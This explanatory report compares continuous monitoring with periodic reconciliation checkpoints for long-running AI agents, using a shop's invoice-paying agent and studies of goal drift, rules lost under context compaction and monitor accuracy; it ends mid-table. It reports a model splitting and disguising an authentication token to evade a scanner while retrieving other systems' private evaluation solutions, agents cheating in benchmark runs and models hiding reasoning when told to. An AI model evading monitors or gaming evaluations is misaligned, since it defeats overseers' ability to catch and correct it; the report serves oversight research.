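# Periodic reconciliation checkpoints and continuous oversight for long-running AI agents

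## Two ways to oversee an agent that works for hours or days

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a file editor, a database or a payment system, over many steps and with little human input. Some agents now work on a single assignment for hours or days. The people responsible for such an agent can watch its actions as they happen, usually with a second program that raises an alarm when something looks wrong. They can also stop the work at intervals and compare what the agent did, and what it reported doing, with records it did not write, as a bookkeeper compares the cash book with the bank statement.

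The second method interrupts the work and raises alarms later, but it may catch drift. Drift is a growing gap between the task and what the agent does, or between the agent's assumptions and the facts. Each action in a drifting run can look acceptable on its own.

### How long agents work, and what a run consists of

In August 2026, agents running on Anthropic's model Claude spent 11 days writing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of agents shared the work, and humans gave mathematical input only through occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

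Eleven days is far from typical. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. In early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of work stretches lasted more than about 45 minutes, nearly double the figure three months earlier. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, used a separate set of Claude Code data and found that the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour.

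The hours and days here are the agent's running time, whereas many published figures about long tasks measure how long the job would take a person. For instance, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed, without intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agent's own running time could be much shorter or longer. An agent that succeeds on a long task may also have had human help. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of the successful tasks worth four to eight human hours had involved at least one human intervention.

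Elapsed time can also overstate how much an agent does. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders stock for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The run lasts most of a month, but the agent acts only in short bursts. For oversight, the number of actions is usually a better measure of length than elapsed time.

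A step is one such action, usually one tool call and its result. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes each step as a cycle in which the model observes its current situation, reasons about what to do and acts. Each action affects what the model sees at the next step, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. The full sequence of steps in one run is the trajectory, and its written log is the transcript. Transcripts get long. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a business agent that makes hundreds of calls to process one loan application, and notes that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

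The state is what is true in the files, databases and accounts the agent works on. An agent's text about the state can be wrong, which is why *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes a software layer that keeps what the model generates separate from the authoritative state and validates each proposed change. In several early attempts at the Fermat project, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The attempt that succeeded used a platform that maintained a graph of theorem statements outside the models, and the agents consulted the graph to decide what to prove next.

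### An agent that pays a shop's invoices

Suppose a small shop gives an agent 200 supplier invoices to process. The owner tells the agent to pay each invoice at the price in the shop's purchase order, provided the goods have arrived, and to keep the ledger up to date. The agent takes five steps for each invoice: it opens the invoice, looks up the purchase order, looks up the delivery note, pays through the bank and writes a ledger entry. The full trajectory is 1,000 steps long.

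The state here consists of the bank balance, the ledger entries and the sums the shop still owes. The bank produces its own statement, the owner wrote the purchase orders before the run began, and the shop's staff signed the delivery notes. These records are independent as long as the agent cannot alter them, so they deserve more trust than the ledger, which the agent writes.

### Monitors, checkpoints and saved states

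A continuous monitor is a program or model that examines the agent's steps as they happen or shortly after. The simplest kind judges one step at a time, such as whether a command may run or a payment may go out. People can do this job too, and often do on short tasks. In Anthropic's data on outside developers' use of its models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says one likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

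At a reconciliation checkpoint, a person or a program compares the agent's accumulated actions, the resulting state and the stated goals with records, and explains or repairs every difference. In the shop, the reviewer would list all payments on the bank statement, match each to a purchase order and a delivery note, and account for any that are left over. The checkpoint stays open while any difference remains unexplained.

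Software engineers also use "checkpoint" to mean a stored copy of the work that a program can return to after a crash, which this report calls a saved state. Restate's *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* illustrates how little a saved state may contain. Suppose a tool has to call an outside service, send an email and write to a database, and the process dies after the email. A restart from the last saved state runs all three steps, repeating the first two because nothing recorded that they had happened. Durable execution, the technique Prakash describes, prevents this by recording the result of every step that touches the outside world, so that a restarted program skips the steps it has finished. Neither technique checks whether those steps were right, so if the shop's ledger holds wrong amounts when the software saves its state, a restart brings them back.

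### Timing, scope and evidence

"Continuous" and "periodic" describe only when checks happen. The two methods usually also differ in how much history they cover and what evidence they use, but a designer can choose the timing, history and evidence separately.

The earliest time to check an action is before it takes effect. After the agent has reasoned about its next action, but before that action runs, the monitor in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) adds it to a graph of the trajectory so far and tests the graph for signs of drift. Other monitors read the log a little later. A checkpoint might come only every 250 steps or once a day.

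The scope of oversight can be a single action, a short window of recent steps, or the whole run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a narrow scope failed. A model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them while the program ran, so the complete token never appeared as one string. OpenAI concluded that steps which look acceptable individually can add up to an outcome nobody would approve, and it built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. The case is only limited evidence for long memory, because the model had openly written in its comments and reasoning that it was getting around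 the scanner, and a monitor that read a single step together with its reasoning might have caught it. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) addresses the harder case, in which a departure from the task becomes visible only over the run so far, and uses a monitor that judges one step or a short window for comparison.

People most easily overlook the choice of what evidence to use. Most monitors read the transcript. In one experiment, *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested monitors built from language models on agent transcripts that carried no information about the fact on which the verdict depended. The monitors performed at chance level however long the transcript was. The paper also proves that this result follows from the experiment's construction, but in practice it means that more history cannot make up for missing evidence. In the Fermat project, by contrast, nobody had to trust the agents' account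 of their 13 million lines. The proof checker Lean checked the work by verifying the logic, and a separate program checked the goal by confirming that the theorem the agents had proved matched the statement in Mathlib, the mathematical community's own library. Few tasks outside mathematics come with such a strict checker.

The choices combine freely, as these examples show.

| When | How much history | What evidence | Example |
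|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously | One action | Transcript | A scanner that blocks any command containing a password |
| Continuously | Whole run so far | Transcript | The trajectory monitor at OpenAI, which can pause a session |
| Continuously | One action | Independent records | A match of each payment against its purchase order before the bank releases the money |
| Continuously | Whole run so far | Independent records | A running total of bank payments minus agreed prices |
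| At intervals | Whole run so far | Transcript | A reviewer who reads the log every evening |
| At intervals | Whole run so far | Independent records | A reconciliation checkpoint every 250 steps |

An experiment that compares the first row with the last changes all three things at once. If the checkpoint finds more drift, that may be because it uses the purchase orders and the bank statement. A continuous monitor with access to those records might find just as much drift, and find it sooner.

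### A slow error and an abrupt one

Suppose the shop's checkpoints fall after steps 250, 500, 750 and 1,000, or once every 50 invoices. From invoice 61 onwards, suppliers add a $10 delivery charge that is not in the purchase orders. The first such invoice is for $510 instead of the agreed $500. The agent pays it at step 304, writes itself a note that small delivery charges are normal, and pays the extra $10 on every later invoice.

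A monitor that checks one payment at a time compares a $510 invoice with a $510 payment and finds that they match. If it also has the $500 purchase order, it can detect the $10 difference, but honest invoices also differ from their orders by a few dollars because of rounding or short deliveries. An owner who doesn't want constant alarms will set a tolerance of perhaps $15, so every overpayment passes. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory could notice that the invoices are now always higher than the orders, but only while the agent keeps opening the purchase orders. Once the agent relies on its own note instead, the agreed prices no longer appear in the transcript. The monitor might still flag the missing lookups, but it couldn't calculate the loss.

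The checkpoint after step 250 correctly finds nothing. At step 500, the reviewer adds up the bank payments and the purchase orders and finds that the shop has overpaid by $400 over 40 invoices. This is 196 steps after the first overpayment. Without any check, the loss reaches $1,400 by the end of the run. The reviewer finds the loss by comparing totals, not by stopping the agent. A reviewer who checked the same 40 invoices one by one, with the same $15 tolerance, would pass them all. A program that kept the running total in the fourth row of the table could raise the alarm well before step 500.

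In a different run, the agent pays the right amounts, but at step 620 it gets an error message when it tries to enter invoice 124 in the ledger. It then issues a command that would delete the ledger, including the 123 earlier entries, and create an empty one. A step-level monitor can flag this command without any history, because deleting the ledger is alarming by itself. The shop loses nothing if the monitor acts before the command runs, but if the monitor reads the log a moment later, even a prompt alarm comes after the ledger has been deleted.

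The checkpoint comes at step 750, 130 steps after the deletion. By then the agent has handled 26 more invoices without a ledger to check which earlier ones it has paid, so it could pay one twice if a supplier sends a reminder. The reviewer can readily repair the damage, though, because a saved state from step 500 restores the first 100 entries and the bank statement lists the 24 payments the agent made between step 500 and the deletion.

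### The question as a test

An experimenter could compare the designs at equal cost and an equal false-alarm rate by planting known kinds of errors at known steps in otherwise sound runs and giving each design the same runs. For each kind of error, the experimenter would measure the share each design finds and the detection delay, which is the number of steps or the time between the start of drift and the alarm.

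The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable steps or runs that a monitor flags. A fair comparison of continuous monitoring and checkpoints has to count false alarms per run. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable steps will raise about ten false alarms in a clean run of 1,000 steps, while four checkpoints, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, will disturb only about one clean run in 25.

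If each step of the invoice run adds 100 tokens to the transcript, a monitor that reads every step once reads 100,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole transcript after each step reads about 50 million. Rereading everything so far at each of four checkpoints comes to 250,000 tokens, plus the work of fetching the bank statement and the purchase orders. Summaries and stored computation can shrink the 50 million considerably, so the gap depends on implementation as well as on the choice of method. Checkpoints also leave the agent idle and, where a person does the reconciling, take up that person's time.

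## How a long-running agent drifts from its task

A long-running agent can drift in three ways. It can begin to pursue a different goal, it can lose an instruction from memory, or its beliefs about the state of its environment can become wrong. Beliefs here are the assumptions in the agent's text, about things such as files and accounts, that its actions rely on.

In the invoice run, an agent with a changed goal might put fast payment ahead of the agreed price because suppliers keep sending reminders. An agent that has lost an instruction might pay for goods that have not arrived. An agent with a wrong belief might pay invoice 118 a second time because it assumes the first payment failed.

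Each of these ends in a wrong payment, but a reviewer would find the causes in different places. A changed goal shows in the pattern of the agent's choices. To find a lost instruction, the reviewer has to compare the owner's original request with the text the agent now works from. A wrong belief may leave nothing unusual in the transcript, in which case the reviewer can find it only by checking the belief against the actual state.

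### Agents that drift towards another goal

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured changes of goal by putting language models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, set the model's goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. No stock served both goals. At each step, representing one quarter of trading, the model received new prices and bought or sold stocks.

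In some runs, emails and news articles pushed the agent towards the other goal for 30 steps. For example, an investor might tell an agent with orders to cut emissions that pension funds needed better returns. No message told the agent to change its goal. In other runs, the system prompt told the agent to pursue the other goal for a while, as a means to its main goal, and then to switch back. The agent pursued the other goal for up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, before the switch, and the whole context could exceed 100,000 tokens.

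The researchers scored two kinds of drift, each from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores over 20 random seeds. For drift through action, they measured how much less of its available budget the agent put into the right stocks than in an undisturbed run. If the share was 80% in the undisturbed run and 60% in the other, the score is 0.2. For drift through inaction, which applies after a switch of goals, they measured how much more of the final portfolio was still in the wrong stocks than in the undisturbed run.

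All four models drifted, but to very different degrees. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, agents with the profit goal reached action scores between 0.51 and 0.93 under pressure, and agents with the emissions goal reached 0.25 to 0.37. A more emphatic prompt reduced this drift significantly but did not prevent it when agents had to switch back from a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction. Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought the right stocks after the switch but kept more of the wrong ones the longer the first phase had lasted.

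Context length alone did not explain the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one meaningless message of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies, possibly because the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

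These results come from models that are long out of date, and the researchers advised against using the test to compare later models because the best agent hardly drifted in it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading task with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every newer model stayed at or near zero drift over 30 steps of pressure.

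The researchers then gave the same models a context in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps, and had them continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Models that reason at length before they act resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

In a harder version, GPT-4o mini completed a 32-step temporary phase and ten more steps before the handover, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within the next ten steps. Most of the other models recognised the right goal and invested each new quarterly budget correctly, but kept the unsuitable stocks they had taken over. A monitor that judged one purchase at a time would have missed this, because the fault was in the task's state, the portfolio.

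The size of the effect depends on the set-up. The handovers under pressure all used a single GPT-4o mini run. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly stated that existing holdings counted towards the goal, so some of the apparent drift may be a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction. In a second simulation, where the agent set the order of the queue in an emergency room, most models recovered after the handover.

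A model's own earlier actions can also set a bad example. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Correcting a drifting agent's instructions or replacing it with a better model may therefore do little to fix the drift if the new run starts from the old transcript.

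### Instructions that disappear when the context is compacted

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's history outgrows the window, the agent's software replaces it with something shorter, which *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls context compaction. Usually a model writes a summary and the agent continues from it. Whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way, and that compaction removes 90–99% of the tokens, with no guarantee that two runs keep the same information.

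*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether rules survive compaction. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on emails to outside addresses or on purchases above $100. A long stretch of harmless work followed, and then a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in the context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes.

The agents broke the rule because it was missing from the summary. When Chen added the rule back to a summary that had led the model GLM-5.1 to violations in 60% of episodes, violations returned to zero. In 81 compacted episodes across several models, the agents never broke a rule that remained in the summary, but broke 40% of those that had been dropped. Compaction had the largest effect on company-specific rules, raising violations by 50 percentage points. The increase was only 6 points for acts that models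 tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction did not affect rules in the system prompt because the software left that part of the context unchanged.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found something similar with an email agent. They asked it to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction and a neutral prompt to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary had omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. In the other 47 sessions where the instruction was missing, the agent deleted nothing, so a missing rule often does no visible harm at first.

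Long-running agents compact their context many times. Each new summary usually builds on the previous one, so losses compound, as *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) used Claude Code's own compaction prompt to repeatedly halve 20 configuration files containing developers' standing instructions for agents. After one round 53% of the safety rules survived, and after five rounds 10% did, though the test used only the files and not running agents. The paper also illustrates the difficulty any summariser has with rules that aren't worded as rules, such as a note that a patient is allergic to penicillin, which contains no "never" or "must".

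*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test. Its agents worked on demanding tasks with time limits of six to ten hours, such as rebuilding a program without access to its source code. More frequent compaction made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because the agents could recover their progress by rereading their own files. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports a much larger effect. After compaction to a tenth of the context, agents completed on average only 57% of the tasks they had reliably solved before. The results may differ because the agents in the longer tasks had so much of their work on disk.

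The three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access, were not in any file. Although the prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints, the first summary dropped about one rule on average and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per compaction, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which does not include the rules.

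Estimates of how many rules survive vary widely.

| Study | What the model compacted | Rules that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Long conversations and agent logs with an inserted rule | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Coding logs with rules from the original request | 28.6% at most |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Configuration files, halved in each round | 53% after one round, 10% after five |
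| Salle and colleagues | Runs that rebuild a program | 69% in the first summary, 36% in the tenth |
| Salle and colleagues | Real sessions between people and a coding agent | 81% |

Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models and inserted their rules into filler text, so the 81% from real sessions is probably closer to current practice. But losses in those sessions varied greatly by kind of instruction. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build and 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. In the program-rebuilding runs, the first summaries lost 31% of the rules against cheating. In both of these quite different measurements, a single compaction lost about a third of the prohibitions.

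It is less clear how much harm this loss does in ordinary work. Chen and the email researchers designed their sessions so that a tempting request came soon after the loss. In the program-rebuilding runs, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot have caused them to start. OpenAI has also found that its models remember instructions less well on long runs, so compaction is not the only way to lose an instruction.

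Software can prevent much of the loss by keeping the rules in a separate list and adding them to every summary. In Chen's main experiment, this took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a similar list that a small model compiled from the user's messages kept over 90% of the rules. A monitor needs such a list too, because if it reads only the agent's compacted context, it lacks the same rules as the agent.

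### Beliefs that no longer match the state

Compaction can also leave an agent with false beliefs. *KVMem* (2026) explains that because a summary omits details, two different histories can produce the same summary, and an agent that sees only the summary cannot tell which happened. Suppose the bank accepts the payment for invoice 118 in one run and rejects it in another, and both summaries read "invoices 101 to 120 processed". The agent will treat the invoice the same way in both runs, which will be wrong in one of them.

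Exact figures and exceptions are the first details lost in a summary, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). A bookkeeper depends on these details. A summary that records 19 successful payments and one rejected payment as "payments made" is broadly accurate, but it omits that the shop still owes the rejected payment.

An agent can also form false beliefs without compaction. A tool may return an incomplete result, or a colleague may change a record after the agent has read it. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) describes systems that lose information or send it to the wrong place while every component reports success. The agent then reasons soundly from a false premise and may wrongly report that the work is complete.

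There is less evidence on this process than on goals and rules. The argument about identical summaries proves that such errors can happen, but not how often they do. Hafez and colleagues propose measures that might reveal lost information, but they could not test how well the measures detect such faults because the conversations they analysed contained no known examples. In at least one case from real work, the early attempts at the Fermat proof, agents lost track of the project's state.

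### A median of 73 interactions, in simulation

Knowing when drift usually begins helps an owner decide how often to check an agent. In a simulation reported in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), drift began after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. Rath did not observe these figures in working agents.

The simulation covered 847 workflows in which several agents cooperate. Rath scored their stability from 0 to 1 on an index that combines 12 measures, such as how consistent the answers are and how often a human has to step in. Rath defined drift as starting when the index fell below 0.85. Simulated task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. The paper reports this as a 42% reduction, which is a relative figure; the absolute drop is about 37 percentage points.

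All these numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions about agents. The onset of drift also depends on the threshold. Rath's own detection rule requires the index to stay below 0.75 for three windows in a row, so it would detect drift later than the first dip below 0.85.

In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) nevertheless use the figure as evidence about real agents. They argue that agents without adaptive controls break a safety limit within hundreds of operations. They mention that Rath simulated the workflows, but cite the median under the heading "Anchoring to observed data". The simulated median does not justify a checkpoint every 73 steps. In the trading experiments, which used actual models, one agent drifted badly after a temporary phase of 16 steps, while another hardly drifted after a phase of 64.

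### Slow and abrupt drift

An agent's goal tends to shift slowly under pressure. Each choice differs little from the one before, so a monitor that compares each step only with recent ones may miss the shift. The monitor has to compare the agent's choices with the assigned goal or with the agent's behaviour at the start. Inherited drift is abrupt, because the new model can go wrong from its first step. The new model has no earlier good behaviour of its own for comparison, so the monitor can only use the assigned goal.

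A false belief often begins with a single event, such as an overlooked error message, but its effects build up as the agent bases more work on it. The $10 delivery charges accumulated this way after one mistaken note. Such an error becomes easier to detect by comparing totals as the discrepancy grows over time, but the loss grows too.

An agent loses a rule abruptly. The rule is in the context before a compaction and missing afterwards, so the software can log exactly when it was lost. Each further compaction is another chance to lose a rule, and in Chen's tests the violation rate rose from zero to 78% over four rounds. The resulting damage may come long after the rule is lost.

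Suppose the shop's software compacts the context at 40,000 tokens, which the agent reaches at step 400, and the summary omits the condition that the goods must have arrived. The goods for the next 49 invoices have arrived, so every payment is correct. Invoice 130 is for goods that never came, and the agent pays it at step 649. A reviewer who only matches payments with delivery notes at the checkpoint after step 500 finds no incorrect payment, because the agent hasn't made one yet. If the reviewer also compares the agent's summary with the owner's instructions, they find the missing condition 149 steps before the bad payment.

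## Judging each step as it happens, and what this misses

A step-level monitor scores each action using the information it receives about that action. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm or blocks the action. In the invoice run, it would make this check 1,000 times, usually with no memory of its earlier results.

### From an action to an alarm

The monitor usually receives the tool's name, the arguments the agent passes to it, and the result. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a range of monitors that work from these three items. For a payment, they would be the bank's payment tool, the supplier and amount, and the bank's confirmation. A monitor that acts before the payment goes out has only the first two, because the bank hasn't confirmed anything yet.

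Some monitors also read the agent's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working out what to do. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A $510 payment looks like any other, but if the agent writes that the order says $500 and that small delivery charges are normal, the monitor can spot the mistake at once.

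However, visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026; summarised in AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and when told to leave things out of it, they are better at doing so. The tests of this second ability used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary work. But even an honest agent gives a monitor less to read if it no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

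The score can come from a fixed rule, such as one that flags every command to delete a file, or from a language model. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a model plus a prompt. The model reads the user's requests, the tool calls and their results, and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. That monitor scores a whole run, but a step-level judge works the same way on a single step. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* instead uses fixed algorithms to detect drift, partly because model judges make mistakes.

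Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* found a steep trade-off for a monitor that updated a risk score after every step and stopped the run as soon as the score crossed the threshold. When the threshold was set to stop at most 5% of successful runs by mistake, the monitor stopped about 20% of failing runs between the decisive error and the end. Raising that limit to 20% of successful runs increased the share of failing runs stopped in this window to about 41%. The scores were based on the whole run so far, so the trade-off also applies to monitors that take earlier steps into account.

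An alarm can trigger an automated safeguard or a human review, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains. A monitor that runs before an action can also hold the action until someone decides whether to allow it.

### Keyword rules and judges with little memory

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and send the summary to the team. The agent reads customer emails, saves some of the text in a working file and sends an email. Each action is normal for the task, but if the email it sends contains customers' personal details, the agent has leaked data.

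Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, call this pattern safety drift, in which every step looks safe in its immediate context but the run as a whole breaks a safety rule. They wrote 40 tasks, ten each in data handling, system administration, research and communication, and code debugging. An agent running on Claude Sonnet attempted each task several times in a simulated environment, producing 357 runs averaging 8.3 steps. The researchers set aside 72 runs for testing, 38 with a violation and 34 without.

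They compared three simple monitors with one of their own. The first, a keyword monitor, flagged any use of a network tool, such as one that sends email, and any execution of code with sensitive data. The second used Claude Haiku to classify each action as a violation or not, without access to earlier steps. The third also gave it the three most recent actions. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

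| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 44.7% (30–60%) | 55.9% (39–71%) |
| Judge without history | 52.6% (37–68%) | 38.2% (24–55%) |
| Judge with a three-step window | 57.9% (42–72%) | 47.1% (31–63%) |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor | 94.7% (83–99%) | 11.8% (5–27%) |

The keyword rule flagged a larger share of the safe runs than of the violating ones, so flagged runs were less likely than unflagged ones to contain a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute the rule's low detection rate to timing, because it can respond only when the agent uses a dangerous tool, which is often too late. Using the rule to block tool calls before they run would reduce the timing problem, but it would still interrupt more than half of the safe runs.

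The judge without history did somewhat better. With a three-step window, the judge detected 22 violating runs instead of 20, but it also flagged 16 safe runs instead of 13. The researchers conclude that the extra context made the judge flag more runs without making it better at telling violating runs from safe ones. The difference between the two judges could easily be chance, because there were so few runs and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

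### A forecast that depends on the kind of task

Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor estimates how likely the run is to reach a violation soon. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has read sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network, such as sending an email, reaches the violated level and stays there.

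The forecast comes from a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. The researchers estimated these chances from 285 training runs. An agent at the mild level has a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of committing a violation. From elevated, the chance of a violation at the next step is 7%. The chance that an agent at the mild level commits a violation within two steps is therefore

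13% + (74% × 13%) + (13% × 7%) ≈ 24%.

The paper's figure over five steps is 46.3%. The monitor looks up the current forecast after each step and raises an alarm if the forecast exceeds a threshold. On average, the alarm came 3.7 steps before the violation. The lookup takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond, while a call to the judge takes about 0.6 seconds.

The chain also implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs forever. This is because exposure to data and tools never decreases in the model and no state represents a finished task, whereas real agents finish their tasks and stop.

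The forecasts depend heavily on the kind of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, but only 4 of the 90 system-administration runs and 2 of the 67 debugging runs did. The researchers therefore fitted a separate chain to each category. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level has an 85.1% chance of committing a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance is below 5% whatever level the agent starts from.

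The monitor had access to each run's category, while the keyword rule and the judges did not, and this may explain its whole advantage. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without reading any steps, would have matched the monitor's results exactly. Because the researchers kept the mix of categories and violations the same in the test set, this rule would have detected 36 of the 38 violating runs and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe ones. The experiment gives good reason to set different thresholds for different kinds of task, but it doesn't show that following the sequence of steps adds anything.

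The labels may also have favoured the monitor. Its forecasts rely on the same tool-level rules that labelled 85% of the steps, and these rules cannot account for what an email contains. If the agent removed all personal details before sending a summary, the run could still count as a violation. A judge that read the email and rightly approved it would then be marked as having missed a violation. The longest run had only 25 steps, so the results provide little evidence about agents that take hundreds.

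### Judging before the outcome is known

A monitor that judges each step as it happens has no information about how the work turns out, even if it has a full record of the earlier steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on physics solutions, with and without information about how each solution turned out. Three models answered 79 difficult questions in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. Physicists and a debate between two AI models identified the first false step in each faulty solution, and the lead author resolved disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 had no errors, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

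Eight models then served as monitors. In one condition, they read the finished solution. In another, they read one step at a time, along with the question and all earlier steps, and a solution counted as flagged if the monitor flagged any step.

The monitors did slightly worse when judging each step than when judging finished solutions, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.614 compared with 0.637. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of clean solutions passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The monitors also identified the first false step less often when judging each step, in 19.6% of faulty solutions compared with 26.1%.

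Yeadon and colleagues warn that they did not match the two conditions for cost or information. A monitor judging each step has no conclusion to check and makes many more decisions, each of which could be a false alarm. The researchers therefore treat the gap in accuracy as a sign that live monitoring can be harder, not as a measure of how much harder. The gap is also small, since the step-by-step accuracy of 0.614 lies within the 95% confidence interval for finished solutions (0.605 to 0.666).

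The false-alarm rate here depended far more on the choice of monitor than on whether the monitor judged individual steps or finished solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the clean solutions when judging each step, which makes it unusable for deciding when to interrupt an agent. But it flagged about 92% when it read the solutions whole, so the step-by-step format cannot explain its false alarms. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate monitor, flagged only 3–4% in either condition.

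A reviewer who waits until a run has finished still has reason to examine its steps as well as its outcome. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that a judge that reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply misses faults in the agent's tool use that the same model can find when told to check each step.

Yeadon and colleagues found a much larger effect when they gave the monitors the correct answer and told them it was reliable. Balanced accuracy on finished solutions rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Detection improved on solutions with a wrong answer, where a monitor can find a fault just by comparing the two answers, but not measurably on the 24 solutions with a right answer and faulty reasoning.

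The monitors also flagged a smaller share of faulty solutions, by 39 percentage points, when the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the known correct one than when they gave no reference at all. For the shop, this means a purchase order helps a monitor catch a wrong amount only if the order is genuine. If the agent can edit the order to match the invoice, the monitor may do worse than it would with no order.

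### How false alarms accumulate

Even a monitor that is rarely wrong about a single step can disturb most long runs. Let a be the probability that the monitor wrongly flags an acceptable step. It passes that step with probability 1 − a. If its errors on different steps are independent, it passes all n steps of a clean run with probability (1 − a)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

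1 − (1 − a)^n.

If the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, it passes a clean run of 200 steps with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%, and flags the other 87%. The table gives the same calculation for other run lengths, and the rate per step that would keep false alarms to 5% of clean runs.

| Steps in a clean run | Runs flagged at 1% per step | Runs flagged at 0.1% per step | Rate per step needed to flag only 5% of runs |
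|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% | 0.10% |
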